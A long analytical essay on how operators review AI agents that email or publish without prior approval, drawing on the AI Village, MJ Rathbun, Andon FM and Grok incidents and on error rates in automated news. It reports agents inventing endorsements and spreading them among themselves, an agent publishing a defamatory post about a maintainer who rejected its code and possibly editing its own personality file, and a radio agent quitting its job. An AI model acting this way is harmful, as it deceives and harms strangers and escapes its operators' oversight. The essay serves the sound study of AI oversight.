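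Every essay also carries a disclaimer that Opus 3 "does not speak on behalf of Anthropic" and that the company does "not necessarily endorse its claims or perspectives", according to *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. This helps readers who might mistake an essay for company policy. But Anthropic's staff read each essay before choosing to post it, and they remain responsible for that choice. A reader who finds a false accusation in an essay can fairly ask why the reviewer approved it.

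### The AI Village's emails in autumn 2025

At first, agents in the AI Village could send email without a person's approval. Sage, the charity that runs the Village, gives each agent a computer and a Google account so that the public can see how well agents perform real tasks. In autumn 2025 the agents wrote to strangers in pursuit of two goals, which were to reduce global poverty as much as they could and to create a popular daily puzzle game.

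*What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, 2025) reports that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most of the emails contained false claims. The models had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. In the version of the post that the software developer Simon Willison quoted that December, the agents "sent" about 300 emails, so the phrase "attempted to send" and the number delivered must have been added later. An incident record should give both numbers, because the attempts show how the agents behave and the deliveries come closer to measuring the harm.

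The gap between the two numbers was due to luck, since an agent that looked up real addresses would have delivered nearly all of the false claims. By Christmas, one of the agents was looking up real addresses.

The agents differed in how truthful their emails were. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails, all truthful. OpenAI's GPT-5 also sent seven, and they showed the same pattern of invented endorsements as the Claude emails. Seven emails is a small sample, though, and Tekofsky found that the Claude models often began truthfully too. In the emails about the puzzle game, most of them departed from the facts after about five to ten messages. One then wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" were using the game. Another made up testimonials and player numbers, and its written reasoning at that point contained only a note that growth figures would "demonstrate relevance".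 Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from the facts at the outset, telling the host of a gaming channel that it had followed him "for years".

This is a problem for an operator who plans to read an agent's first few items and then check less. Anyone who stopped after reading five truthful emails from one of these agents could have missed the false claims that came later. Under Dodge's plan, which requires an opening run of 30 clean items, the operator would have reviewed more emails, and the false claims would have prolonged the review.

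### How a refusal became an endorsement

The emails to charities promoted a web tool that Claude Opus 4.1 had built to help people find out which benefits they could claim. Only Heifer International answered. Two of its representatives wrote back, one to Opus 4.1 and the other to Sonnet 4.5, and both refused.

Opus 4.1 read Heifer's refusal correctly. Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the charity had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and took this as a sign that Heifer had reviewed the tool. It then told the other agents in the group chat that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that they could use this as "social proof". Over dozens of emails, the four models turned that remark into the following claims.

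| Agent | What its emails claimed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer found the tool "valuable"; Heifer had tested how fast it loaded; a senior director had tested it personally |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and one or two other charities were about to |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Heifer had pointed out the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world |

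The claim about loading speed was partly true, but it was o3, another agent in the village, that had run such a test. Opus 4.1's claim is the strangest, because the software included that agent's notes in every prompt, and the notes recorded both Heifer's refusal and Sonnet 4.5's talk of social proof. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning and suggests that the models held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

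A reviewer might see only one of the later emails. It is polite, fluent and internally consistent. It describes a free tool that might help poor families and mentions that a well-known charity already uses it. The reviewer could check the grammar, follow the link, find a working tool and approve the email in good conscience.

Heifer's two replies would have exposed the error quickly, so the simplest safeguard is to make the agent attach its evidence for any statement about a named person or organisation. The agent's notes would also have exposed it, because the refusal and the supposed endorsement were in the same file. A reviewer who had only the emails could still have become suspicious by reading them in order, since the charity went implausibly fast from finding the tool "valuable" in one message to deploying it worldwide in another. Agreement among the agents should not have reassured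 anyone, because the four models made similar claims after reading the same message in the same chat.

Three hundred emails in two weeks is 150 a week. A reviewer could skim that many in two and a half hours, at a minute each. Looking up a source perhaps takes ten minutes per email, so checking the evidence would take 25 hours a week, which is more than the 20 hours a week the agents now run. An operator in this position needs the agents to write fewer emails as much as it needs a reviewer.

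### Thank-you notes on Christmas Day

On 25 December 2025 the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to thank well-known programmers by email. It wrote to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, and then to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Pike wrote on Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the events from data on the project's website.

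The agent found Pike's address in the public record of a change to Go's code, using a trick that reveals the author's email address. It logged the email as sent six minutes after it logged the address. In the entries Willison published, the agent confirms the address and subject line, looks for the notice that the message was sent, and counts the items in its sent folder before and after. The agent doesn't mention in any of these entries whether Pike would want to hear from it.

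These emails had a different fault from the autumn ones. The letter to Pike listed his achievements and thanked him for them, and neither he nor Willison complained of a factual mistake. A reviewer who checked only for false claims would have approved it. Pike objected to being thanked by a machine at all, so the operator's standard needed rules on both accuracy and whom the agents could contact.

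The letter also included a notice warning Pike that he was dealing with an AI system and that its conversations were public by default. The notice did not calm him. Some onlookers still blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the project, because the agent had signed itself "Claude Opus 4.5". Willison saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic would send such emails. Operators who let an agent sign with its model's name should expect this confusion, and could avoid most of it by putting their own name first.

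Willison argued that the AI Village's November post missed the point by concentrating on the agents' mistakes. He wrote that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the problem was letting them send unsolicited email to real people with no human review. He also held that a human should decide from the start whether to take up a stranger's time, which would rule out an agent that picks its own recipients even if someone approves each message.

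Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, answered in a statement that Willison added to his post. He said the team had changed the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited email and had messaged the agents about it. He thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time, but Pike reacted strongly and other people reacted more negatively than the team had predicted. He defended giving the agents email accounts, since an agent can't organise an event or run a shop without contacting anyone. He conceded that the team should probably have made the change earlier, when the agents first emailed charities.

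That would have been at least five weeks earlier. AI Village's archive dates Tekofsky's account of the false emails to 21 November, so by then the team knew about them in detail and had described them publicly, partly as comedy. Slow detection was therefore only part of the problem. The team also appears to have had no rule for what to do about a known fault. Such a rule could have been as simple as pausing all outgoing email once any agent made a false claim about a real organisation. The agents would then have had no permission to email strangers at Christmas.

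### Approval on request

By June 2026 the team had replaced the outright ban with the approval tool, in which a person checks that each message to a stranger offers what Binksmith calls "substantial value to the human recipient". Some of the agents' goals require them to write first to a venue or a possible customer, which they couldn't legitimately do under the ban. The tool allows such messages, but reviewing them takes someone's attention.

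Under this test, a message should go out only if the reviewer can show that it has substantial value. A thank-you note to a famous programmer would probably fail, because a reviewer who pictured Pike reading it would struggle to name that value. An enquiry to a venue about a paid booking would pass easily. Most of the puzzle-game emails would have been harder to judge, since journalists who cover games do want to hear about new ones, though perhaps not about another copy of an existing puzzle.

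The test works less well on the emails about the benefits tool. A charity does gain from hearing about a useful free tool, and the best evidence that the tool is useful is that another charity has adopted it. The false claim about Heifer therefore makes the email look more valuable to both the reviewer and the recipient. A reviewer who applies the test without checking the facts will most readily approve emails from the agents that exaggerate most. Agents apparently don't have to attach evidence, since the description of the email tool mentions only the recipient and the content.

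Agents need no approval to reply to people who wrote first or to contact AI systems outside the village. The first exemption is unclear in cases like Heifer's. Heifer's refusals were answers to an agent's email, and it is unclear whether the agent's next message would count as a reply or as further outreach. The more natural reading is that Heifer never "reached out", so the agent would still need approval, but an agent might well read the rule the other way. Under the second exemption, messages between AI systems don't waste any person's time. But Sonnet 4.5's error spread because Sonnet 4.5 told other AI systems about it, and an outside agent that picks up a false claim can repeat it to people under its own rules.

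The tool, like the earlier ban, also works only if the agent follows instructions. Willison at first thought this a poor solution, since the team could simply have cut off the email accounts. He then realised that an agent with free use of a computer and the internet could open a new account elsewhere, so some of the control has to come from instructions. This problem is worst for general-purpose agents. An agent has no other way to publish if it can only hand a finished essay to a member of staff, as at Claude's Corner, or if it can only post through a single command that the operator's software controls.

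The village now has more than 15 agents, and few people could read everything they produce. Binksmith acknowledges that there is "a great deal" in their output that the team doesn't look into or notice. The team usually sends them only a few messages a week. With approval on request, the team can focus its limited attention on the moments when an agent is about to affect somebody outside the village, and leave the rest of the agent's work largely unread. Reading every post that names someone and only a sample of the rest follows the same principle.

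### Telling a good agent from a lenient reviewer

The village's history is weak evidence of how much human approval changed the agents' behavior. Before anyone reviewed the emails, four agents tried to send about 300 in two weeks, most of them containing false claims. Binksmith's account of the approval tool gives no comparable figures for the period after it was introduced, such as how many requests the agents made or how many the team denied. Even with those figures, the comparison would be loose, because the team usually sets a new goal each week and adds new models as companies release them. Tekofsky's emails show how much the model alone can matter, since a village made up entirely of Gemini 2.5 Pro might have looked trustworthy without a reviewer.

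A count of refusals would help, but it wouldn't show how many faulty drafts the reviewer approved. Suppose two operators each review 1,000 drafts and refuse 20. The first operator's agent produces 20 faulty drafts, and the reviewer stops them all. The second operator's agent produces 200 faulty drafts, and the reviewer stops only one in ten, either because they miss the faults or because they don't mind them. Both operators report a refusal rate of 2%, but the first publishes no faulty items, while the second publishes 180 among 980, or about 18%.

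A second reader can distinguish the two cases with little work by rereading a random sample of the second operator's approved items. If this reader recognises every fault, the chance of finding none in 20 items is only about 2%. A reader who recognises half of the faults needs about 40 items to reach the same figure. The two readers have to apply the same written standard, however, or the result will measure their disagreement about what counts as a fault. Phrases such as "substantial value" and "a high bar" are vague enough for two readers to interpret them differently.

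The AI Village team has released over a year of the agents' transcripts to researchers. If these include the approval requests, they could use them to do this kind of check by counting the denials and rereading a sample of what the team approved. They could also look at how recipients responded, which is better evidence of value than a second reader's opinion, although most recipients of unsolicited email never respond. For Claude's Corner, outsiders can see only the essays that passed. Anthropic could change that by publishing a log, about 13 lines long for the first three months, that lists every essay the model wrote, the prompt behind it, and whether staff published it or why they didn't.

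## Cases in which nobody read the item first

When an agent publishes directly, the public can see a fault as soon as the operator can. How long the operator takes to find out depends on who notices the fault and whether that person can reach the operator. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published a post attacking Shambaugh after he turned down its code, and Shambaugh noticed it himself. He describes the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts.

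### MJ Rathbun

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. On Tuesday 10 February the agent submitted a change meant to make a few lines of matplotlib run faster, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*. Shambaugh rejected it the same day because the project requires a human to be involved in any new code.

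The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. The agent linked to it in a reply under the rejected change. The post's web address, reproduced in Willison (2026), contains the date 11 February. Shambaugh later used public records on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, to work out that the agent had published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity. The agent apologised on Wednesday, according to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026), and continued submitting code to other projects.

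Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. In the statement Shambaugh quotes, they say they wanted to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. The agent scheduled its own work. The operator also told it to blog often so that they could read its posts instead of receiving messages, which made a public blog their main way of monitoring it.

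The agent sometimes consulted the operator. When it mentioned a comment on one of its code changes, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they didn't order the attack or read it before it was published. When the agent reported the bad reaction, the operator told it "you should act more professional" and left it running.

The detection delay may have been short, since the agent reported the trouble itself. The operator apparently knew of the fault but did nothing about it for most of the six days, much as the AI Village team had known about its agents' false emails for weeks. Nobody outside could press the operator to act. The Register emailed the address attached to the agent's account and got no answer, and Shambaugh could only publicly ask anyone running such an agent to check whether it was theirs. If the blog had listed an address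 that a person read, Shambaugh could have complained on the first day.

### A personality file that the agent could edit

The default version of OpenClaw's personality file, SOUL.md, tells the agent that the file is "yours to evolve". MJ Rathbun's version called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. A section headed "The Only Real Rule" told it not to be an asshole or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training.

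In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator wrote that they didn't know which model had added or changed some of the most combative lines, which were about free speech and not standing down. They suspected that "configuration drift" had occurred after they connected the agent to Moltbook, the social network for agents. Shambaugh thinks people and models both contributed, since some lines have human-looking spelling mistakes and others read like AI writing. The file also included an instruction for the agent to tell its user about any change. If the agent added those lines, it either ignored that instruction or sent a message that the operator overlooked.

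Better records could have settled this. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) comes with a tool that combines an OpenClaw installation's logs, session transcripts and configuration changes into a single timeline. Even dated copies of the file would have shown when each line appeared. An operator could also have the software send them any changed lines every morning, which would take less than a minute to read on most days. In this case, the operator could then have asked why an agent that fixes code needed an instruction not to stand down.

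### How much did a person steer it?

The operator is anonymous and has an interest in seeming uninvolved. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. The 59 hours of activity are good evidence that software did the work, but the operator could have sent it an instruction at any time. I think the apology is more informative, because an operator who wanted a fight had little reason to let the agent apologise and then attack nobody else.

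Other evidence suggests that a person was behind the post. The operator waited six days, never gave a name, and could have made up the personality file. Willison thought the post looked like something an OpenClaw agent might write unprompted, but added that it would be trivial to prompt one to write it.

Shambaugh argues that it matters little whether the agent was told to attack, because either way harassment now takes little effort and is hard to trace. That is true for the people attacked, but the difference matters more to someone deciding how much to review. Review does not protect against an operator who wants the attack published, so the case supports closer review only if the agent acted without being told to.

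The repair was incomplete. After Shambaugh asked, the operator shut the agent down or at least stopped its activity on GitHub. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize". Accounts conflict on whether the post stayed up. The Register found it gone and couldn't tell who had removed it, while Shambaugh later wrote that it had stayed up after the agent's apology.

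Shambaugh estimated, without counting, that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its post instead of to his account or the full discussion. This fits the usual pattern, in which people who read an accusation often never see the reply. Shambaugh was also unusually well placed to respond, because he already knew how OpenClaw agents worked and had several hours to work on a rebuttal that same day.

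### Andon FM

Andon Labs, an AI safety and research group, lets agents run real businesses to see what happens. Its *We let four AIs run radio stations* (13 May 2026) introduced four internet radio stations, each run by a different model. According to Gizmodo's *An Experiment Put LLMs in Charge of Radio Stations*, each model started with $20 for music and was told to develop a radio personality and make a profit. Each was also told that, as far as it knew, it would broadcast forever. The agents ran the stations 24 hours a day, choosing the songs, planning the schedule and writing everything they said on air.

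At first, Gemini's station introduced its songs sensibly. After 96 hours it started listing historical disasters and matching them with music. It described the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, and then played the dance song "Timber" because of its line about something "going down". Later it called its listeners "biological processors" and blamed censorship for its small music library, which was actually small because the station had run out of money.

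Grok's station had the most obvious faults. It announced sponsors that didn't exist, read out reasoning that wasn't meant for broadcast, and talked repeatedly about UFOs. At one point it gave an identical weather report every three minutes. Eventually it played music with almost no talk.

On its station, Claude talked about labour unions, strikes and work-life balance, then decided that broadcasting without a break was inhumane and tried to quit. Operators could disagree about whether the political talk was a fault, but a station that stops broadcasting has failed by almost any standard. GPT's station was the most restrained. It mostly broadcast something between short fiction and slam poetry, with very little about current events in two months on air. That would be a fault to an operator who wanted a news station, but might please one who wanted late-night atmosphere.

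Gizmodo gives a start time only for Gemini's drift, so readers can't compare how quickly the four models drifted. Andon also ran only one station per model. A second Gemini station might have drifted toward a different subject or not drifted at all.

### What changed when people began to listen

The stations had broadcast to almost nobody for months before Andon publicised them in May. Shimabukuro (2026), an article written with ChatGPT's help, summarises a follow-up that Andon published in July. Thousands of people tuned in after the launch, and Andon gave the agents a telephone line. Claude's station often acknowledged particular listeners and became the most popular of the four.

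The listeners also caused new faults. Somebody paid Grok's station one dollar, and it treated them as a major sponsor and mentioned them 131 times. Others coaxed Gemini's station into switching languages and, once, into broadcasting a Nazi marching song, for which it apologised. Before the launch, the main risk was that an agent would get stuck repeating itself. Afterwards, strangers could steer it, as they can when an operator lets a social media account answer replies.

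Few people heard any of this live. Gemini's station had 9,700 listening hours between 14 May and 7 July, an average of about seven listeners at any moment. Claude's averaged about nine. A small live audience is only partly reassuring, because a person who tricks a station into playing a Nazi march is quite likely to record it.

Andon's strongest reported intervention was to pause Grok's station after its output had deteriorated badly. A pause stops the harm but doesn't repair the agent, which may well resume the same behavior if the operator restarts it with the same notes and recent history.

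### Void's limits, test mode and backups

*void* has persistent memory and publishes posts that no person has read first. Its documentation, which the agent wrote, describes the controls that its administrator, Cameron Pfiffer, can use instead of reviewing posts in advance.

Some settings limit how much the agent says. The software can skip conversations above a chosen length, although the default is no limit. It can also answer listed accounts only 10% of the time, a setting meant mainly for other bots. Two bots that always answer each other could go on indefinitely, but if one answers only a tenth of the time, most exchanges end immediately. The agent also has a tool for signalling that its activity should halt, which helps only when the model detects that something is wrong.

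The software puts notifications it permanently fails to process into an "errors" folder for review, and puts notifications the agent chose not to answer into a second folder. Neither folder would contain a cruel reply that the agent posted successfully. An operator who checked only the errors folder would learn whether the software was working, but not what the agent had said to people.

In test mode, the agent processes real mentions, but the software sends nothing and leaves the queue intact. An operator can read what the agent would have said to actual people and then let the agent answer them. The operator can switch on this form of pre-publication review for an afternoon, for example after editing the agent's instructions.

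The software also keeps versioned backups of the agent by default, so an operator can compare its current personality with last month's and restore the older one, which MJ Rathbun's operator apparently couldn't do. However, the sample command for running several bots at once turns the backups off, so anyone who copies it loses them. The documentation lists Pfiffer's own Bluesky account for enquiries, so someone with a complaint can reach a person.

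The documentation describes only one content failure, in which old archive material displaced the current task. The fix was a special prompt for the step that summarises the agent's history. Neither the failure nor its discovery is dated, so the detection delay is unknown.

### Grok on X, and why a change should restart close review

A change by the operator can alter every reply at once, whereas drift takes days or weeks. Late on 7 July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, updated the software behind Grok's X account, which answers users who mention it. Over the following hours, the account posted replies that praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. Users spread screenshots, and xAI stopped the replies on the afternoon of 8 July.

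In a public apology on 12 July, xAI said the faulty update had been live for about 16 hours. It blamed code that fed instructions to the bot, not the underlying language model. Those instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, it repeated and amplified extremist views in users' posts. xAI removed the old code, reworked the system and said it would publish the new instructions.

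In May 2025, after Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. It promised a stricter review process for such changes and a 24-hour monitoring team. Less than two months later, another change still caused harm for 16 hours.

Few low-stakes channels have an audience close to the size of Grok's, but any operator can make the same mistake by editing a line of instructions. A change to the code that assembles the prompt should also reset the count of clean posts to zero.

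Close review after a change takes little time. If a change makes 5% of posts faulty, a reader who catches every fault has a 95% chance of seeing at least one in the next 59 posts. At 15 seconds each, those posts take about 15 minutes to read. The hypothetical account that posts 20 times a day would need three days to produce them, while a busy reply bot might need a few minutes. If the change makes only 1% of posts faulty, the same 95% chance requires 299 posts, which take about an hour and a quarter to read.

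The choice of test posts matters as much as the number. Grok's new instructions made it copy the tone of the post it was answering, so its replies to 59 polite questions might all have been fine. An operator who changes a reply bot should include hostile messages in the test, ideally real ones from the past. If there is no test mode, the agent can start by answering only a few accounts that the operator knows.

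The best-known earlier example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours because users had got it to post racist and sexual abuse, partly by asking it to repeat their words. Microsoft had tested Tay with users beforehand but said it had overlooked this kind of attack.

### What a daily reading would have caught

If each operator had read all the new output once a day, the results would have varied a good deal with the kind of fault.

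| Fault | How long it lasted | Effect of reading once a day |
|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh | Six days before the operator came forward | Too late to prevent it, but could have brought a deletion and apology within a day |
| Changes to MJ Rathbun's personality file | Unknown | Would probably have caught them, if the operator read the file as well as the blog |
| Gemini's disasters, Grok's weather reports | Long enough to become a pattern | Would have caught them while they were still merely odd |
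| The one-dollar sponsor | 131 mentions | Would probably have prevented many of the mentions |
| The Nazi marching song | One broadcast | Too late |
| Grok's antisemitic replies on X | About 16 hours | Too late for most of them |

Daily reading works well for faults that cause harm through repetition. One strange weather report does no damage, and an operator who notices it can prevent more. At a radio station, the agent writes its words before software turns them into speech, so the operator can skim a transcript in much less time than the broadcast takes. A simple program can also flag repeated passages.

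Reading items only after publication works badly for faults that do most of their harm immediately. A person who reads at the same time every day finds a fault 12 hours after it appears, on average. A 16-hour episode like Grok's has a one in three chance of starting and ending between two daily readings. With two evenly spaced readings a day, at least one would always fall within such an episode, but people would still have seen several hours of it.

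Only a check before publication would have protected Shambaugh. A rule that held any post naming a private individual until the operator approved it would have held this one, which had his full name in the title, and let through ordinary posts about code. The operator would also have had to read the post, and one who answers "you respond, dont ask me" might have approved it unread.

Holding items for review is harder on live radio and in replies, where a delay spoils the product. The station could still have held the few segments in which a listener asked for a particular song or a change of language, and played music in the meantime. No team could approve every reply from a bot as busy as Grok. The practical protections there are testing changes before they go live, checking each reply automatically, and having someone on duty with the authority to switch the bot off.

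### The agents that nobody writes about

MJ Rathbun, Grok and Tay became known because they went wrong in public. Nobody writes articles about an agent that has posted accurate tide times for two years, or about one whose occasional mistakes don't bother anyone. These cases therefore can't show how often publishing agents fail. Shambaugh wrote that the free software behind agents like the one that attacked him was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, but nobody knows how many of those agents published anything.

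The bias also hides faults. Shambaugh recognised what had attacked him, had his own blog and knew how to attract attention. Someone without those advantages might have suffered the same attack and left no public trace, and someone who never searched for their own name might not have found out.

Andon FM is better evidence on this point, because Andon chose its four stations before it knew how they would turn out and reported on all of them. Three of the four developed clear faults within months. Four stations are a very small sample, however, and by the same 95% convention as before, the true share could be as low as about 25%. Andon had also told its agents to develop a personality, which makes odd behaviour more likely. An agent that summarises council meetings may drift much less.

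Operators can avoid the same bias in their own records by noting how many posts they read as well as the faults they found. Three faults in 3,000 posts call for much less review than three in 30, but a list of incidents looks the same in both cases.

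## Error and correction rates in automated news

News organisations have published some of the error counts that are missing from the agent cases. The figures are hard to compare because some come from outside researchers and others from the publisher's own staff, and only some count a vague phrase as an error. It also matters whether a person read the items before publication, since an error rate after review depends on the reviewer as well as the software. Newspapers that people wrote and edited without AI provide a baseline.

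### How often newspapers get things wrong

In 1936 Mitchell Charnley took 1,000 articles from three local newspapers and asked people cited in them to look for errors. They found errors in 46% of the articles. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher, later used the same method on 14 American newspapers, sending out 4,800 stories and receiving 3,287 replies. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that 48% of the returned stories contained at least one factual error, such as a misquotation or a wrong number. Including statements that were technically correct but misleading raises the share to about three in five. More than one person had probably checked these stories, since American papers traditionally have at least two editors review a story before it runs.

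The method relies on the judgement of people with a stake in the story. Earlier research found that reporters often disagreed with their sources about what was wrong, and some of the "errors" were differences of opinion. People who had found a mistake may also have been more willing to reply. But even if every story that wasn't returned was accurate, a third of Maier's sample contained a factual error. In Ireland, researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found only 25 without an error.

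Most of the errors were small. American sources rated the factual errors an average of 2.8 on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). By that measure, an ordinary local newspaper is a low-stakes channel. An operator who expects an agent to make no errors is setting a higher standard than newspapers with professional editors have met.

Maier also checked how often ten newspapers corrected their errors. According to Slate, sources identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, and the papers published corrections for 23 of those stories, or just under 2%. No paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories. Part of the reason is that few sources complained. Maier writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that only about one in ten told the newspaper about an error they had found. Some thought the error was too trivial, and others thought a correction would achieve little or feared reprisals.

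Reporting an error rarely led to a correction, however. Sources said they had reported errors in 130 of the stories, and the papers corrected four of those. The other 19 corrections were to stories whose sources had not reported an error. Complaints can also go unread. In 2009 the Washington Post's ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few of them dating from 2004.

### Earnings reports and a 92-year-old earthquake

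The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, began automating its company earnings stories in July 2014. The software put figures from a data supplier into a template, a text with gaps and rules for filling them. At first, journalists compared each story with the company's press release before publishing it, checking everything from the spelling to the calculations. *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold* reports that the stories began going directly to AP's customers in October 2014.

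Tow Center's *For News Organizations* makes the general recommendation that editors check every story until the error rate is acceptable and then make occasional spot checks. This sequence resembles the first two steps of Dodge's plan but leaves out the third, which is to go back to reading everything when a spot check finds a fault.

AP was soon publishing more than 3,000 automated earnings stories a quarter. In *Automated earnings stories multiply*, White reports that Philana Patterson, the editor in charge, said mistakes were rare and there were "far fewer errors" than when people wrote the reports. She was describing her own project and gave no count for either period. The Tow Center found that a Google search for the stories' correction notices listed thousands of examples, most about minor matters such as where a company had its headquarters. The search results don't give an error rate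 either, and they may list one correction dozens of times because many newspapers republish AP stories.

The best-known error was in an AP story about Netflix in July 2015, which said that the company's shares had fallen 71% since January when they had doubled. As Business Insider's *Humans* explains, Netflix had just split its stock, turning every share into seven. Each new share therefore cost two-sevenths of the January price, which is 71% less. The software calculated that difference correctly but did not adjust for the split.

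Quakebot, a program at the Los Angeles Times, worked in a similar way. It took alerts from the US Geological Survey (USGS), put the details into a prewritten story and left it for an editor to publish. On 21 June 2017 it produced a report of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925. According to USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, someone had been updating the earthquake's location, and the notification software misread the year as 2025 and sent an alert.

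The newspaper told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews every Quakebot story before publication. If so, an editor approved a story based on an alert dated eight years in the future, about an earthquake that people in Los Angeles would have felt before the email arrived. The newspaper also deleted what it called an "automated tweet", which an editor may never have reviewed. Its log includes a note, made at 4:55 p.m., that the report was wrong. That was six minutes after the alert, although the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017) gives 20 minutes. Gizmodo called the false report the program's first known major error in hundreds of reports, which would put the rate of major errors below about one in 200.

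USGS's list of errata is unusually useful because it often gives the time staff took to withdraw a false alarm. Large distant earthquakes sometimes make the automatic system report several local ones that never happened. In three such cases, duty seismologists cancelled the reports within 5, 12 and 15 minutes. But in the 15-minute case, in 2015, a software problem stopped the cancellations from reaching people who had received the alerts by email. In Utah, a staff member once confirmed a false earthquake as real, and the team took about 35 minutes to cancel it.

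USGS accepts some false alarms because, in its experience, stricter standards hold back reports of real earthquakes. After the mistaken alert about a 1925 earthquake, it nevertheless added a step in which a person confirms alerts. Nobody needs to hear about an old earthquake within minutes, so delaying changes to historical records for a check would do very little harm.

### Why language models fail differently

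A template program can only fill gaps in sentences that a person wrote, so its stories will be right if the data are right and the rules cover the case. A tester who has read a few hundred stories has therefore seen most of what the program can do. The remaining errors come from bad data, which Patterson said caused nearly all of AP's errors, or from situations that nobody wrote a rule for. For example, a missing rule for stock splits will cause an error in the story of every company that splits its stock, but adding that rule will fix all of those stories.

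A language model writes each sentence anew. It can misstate correct data, invent a quotation, or summarise the same article correctly once and wrongly the next time. Testing is therefore weaker evidence about the next item than it is with templates, and changing the prompt may remove one kind of error while introducing another. AP's move from checking every story to spot checks made sense for templates, but an operator who does the same with a language model needs to check a larger random sample and keep checking for as long as the agent publishes.

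The errors also differ in how they can be caught. A simple program could have held for review any earnings story in which a share price moved by more than half, or any earthquake report with a date in the future. Such checks would miss an invented quotation, which contains no implausible number, so someone has to compare it with the source.

In January 2023, the American technology site CNET disclosed that an AI tool had helped write 77 articles explaining personal finance. One implied that $10,000 saved at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300. According to B&T, CNET's editor-in-chief said that an editor with expertise in the topic reviewed and fact-checked every article before publication. The site began a full audit only after outsiders pointed out an error, and it then paused the tool. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports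 that CNET corrected 41 of the 77 articles, or 53%.

CNET's own staff counted the articles that needed correction, and they used a broad standard. A small number needed substantial correction, while others had incomplete company names, transposed numbers, vague language or phrases that weren't original. Maier's count of factual errors didn't include vagueness or copying, so his 48% and CNET's 53% don't show which articles were more accurate. CNET's figure does show that expert review before publication missed many problems that CNET later thought worth correcting, and experiments on reviewers help explain why.

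### Bloomberg's 99%

Bloomberg News began putting AI-generated summaries on its articles in January 2025. By late March, The Washington Times (2025) could use a Google search to find at least 20 that Bloomberg had removed after publication. One had wrongly stated that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans. *Bloomberg and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025) reports that The New York Times counted errors on at least three dozen article pages. Bloomberg replied that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards.

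Both figures could be true, and together they show little about how well Bloomberg was catching errors. If Bloomberg published 3,600 summaries, a 1% failure rate would mean three dozen bad ones, and outsiders had found essentially all of them. But Darcy writes that the summaries appeared on most stories, and Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, quoted in MediaPost's *AI In The Bullpen*, puts its output at 5,000 stories a day. If half of those carried a summary for 70 days, there were 175,000 summaries, and a 1% failure rate would mean 1,750 bad ones. Outsiders would then have known about roughly 2% of the bad summaries. Deciding between these readings would require the number of summaries, the standard they had to meet, and the number Bloomberg's staff checked.

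It is also unclear whether a person read the summaries before they were published. Bloomberg said its journalists had "full control" over whether a summary appeared, before and after publication, but some of its staff told Darcy that they couldn't stop the tool from publishing errors.

### The Washington Post's podcast tests

The Washington Post tested its AI-generated podcasts before launching them in December 2025. Its app makes a personalised podcast for each listener from the paper's articles. Staff marked each test script as publishable or not, and were told to fail it when in doubt. Over three rounds, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed, according to an internal review described by Tani (2025) in *‘Iterate through’*.

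This figure measures how often an editor would have hesitated, so the share of scripts with a serious fault must have been lower. The testers aimed to list as many problems as possible, and a single mispronounced name might have been enough for some of them to object to a script. The figure is also not directly comparable to Maier's, because the scripts retold articles that the Post had already edited, and any errors they introduced were in addition to those in the articles.

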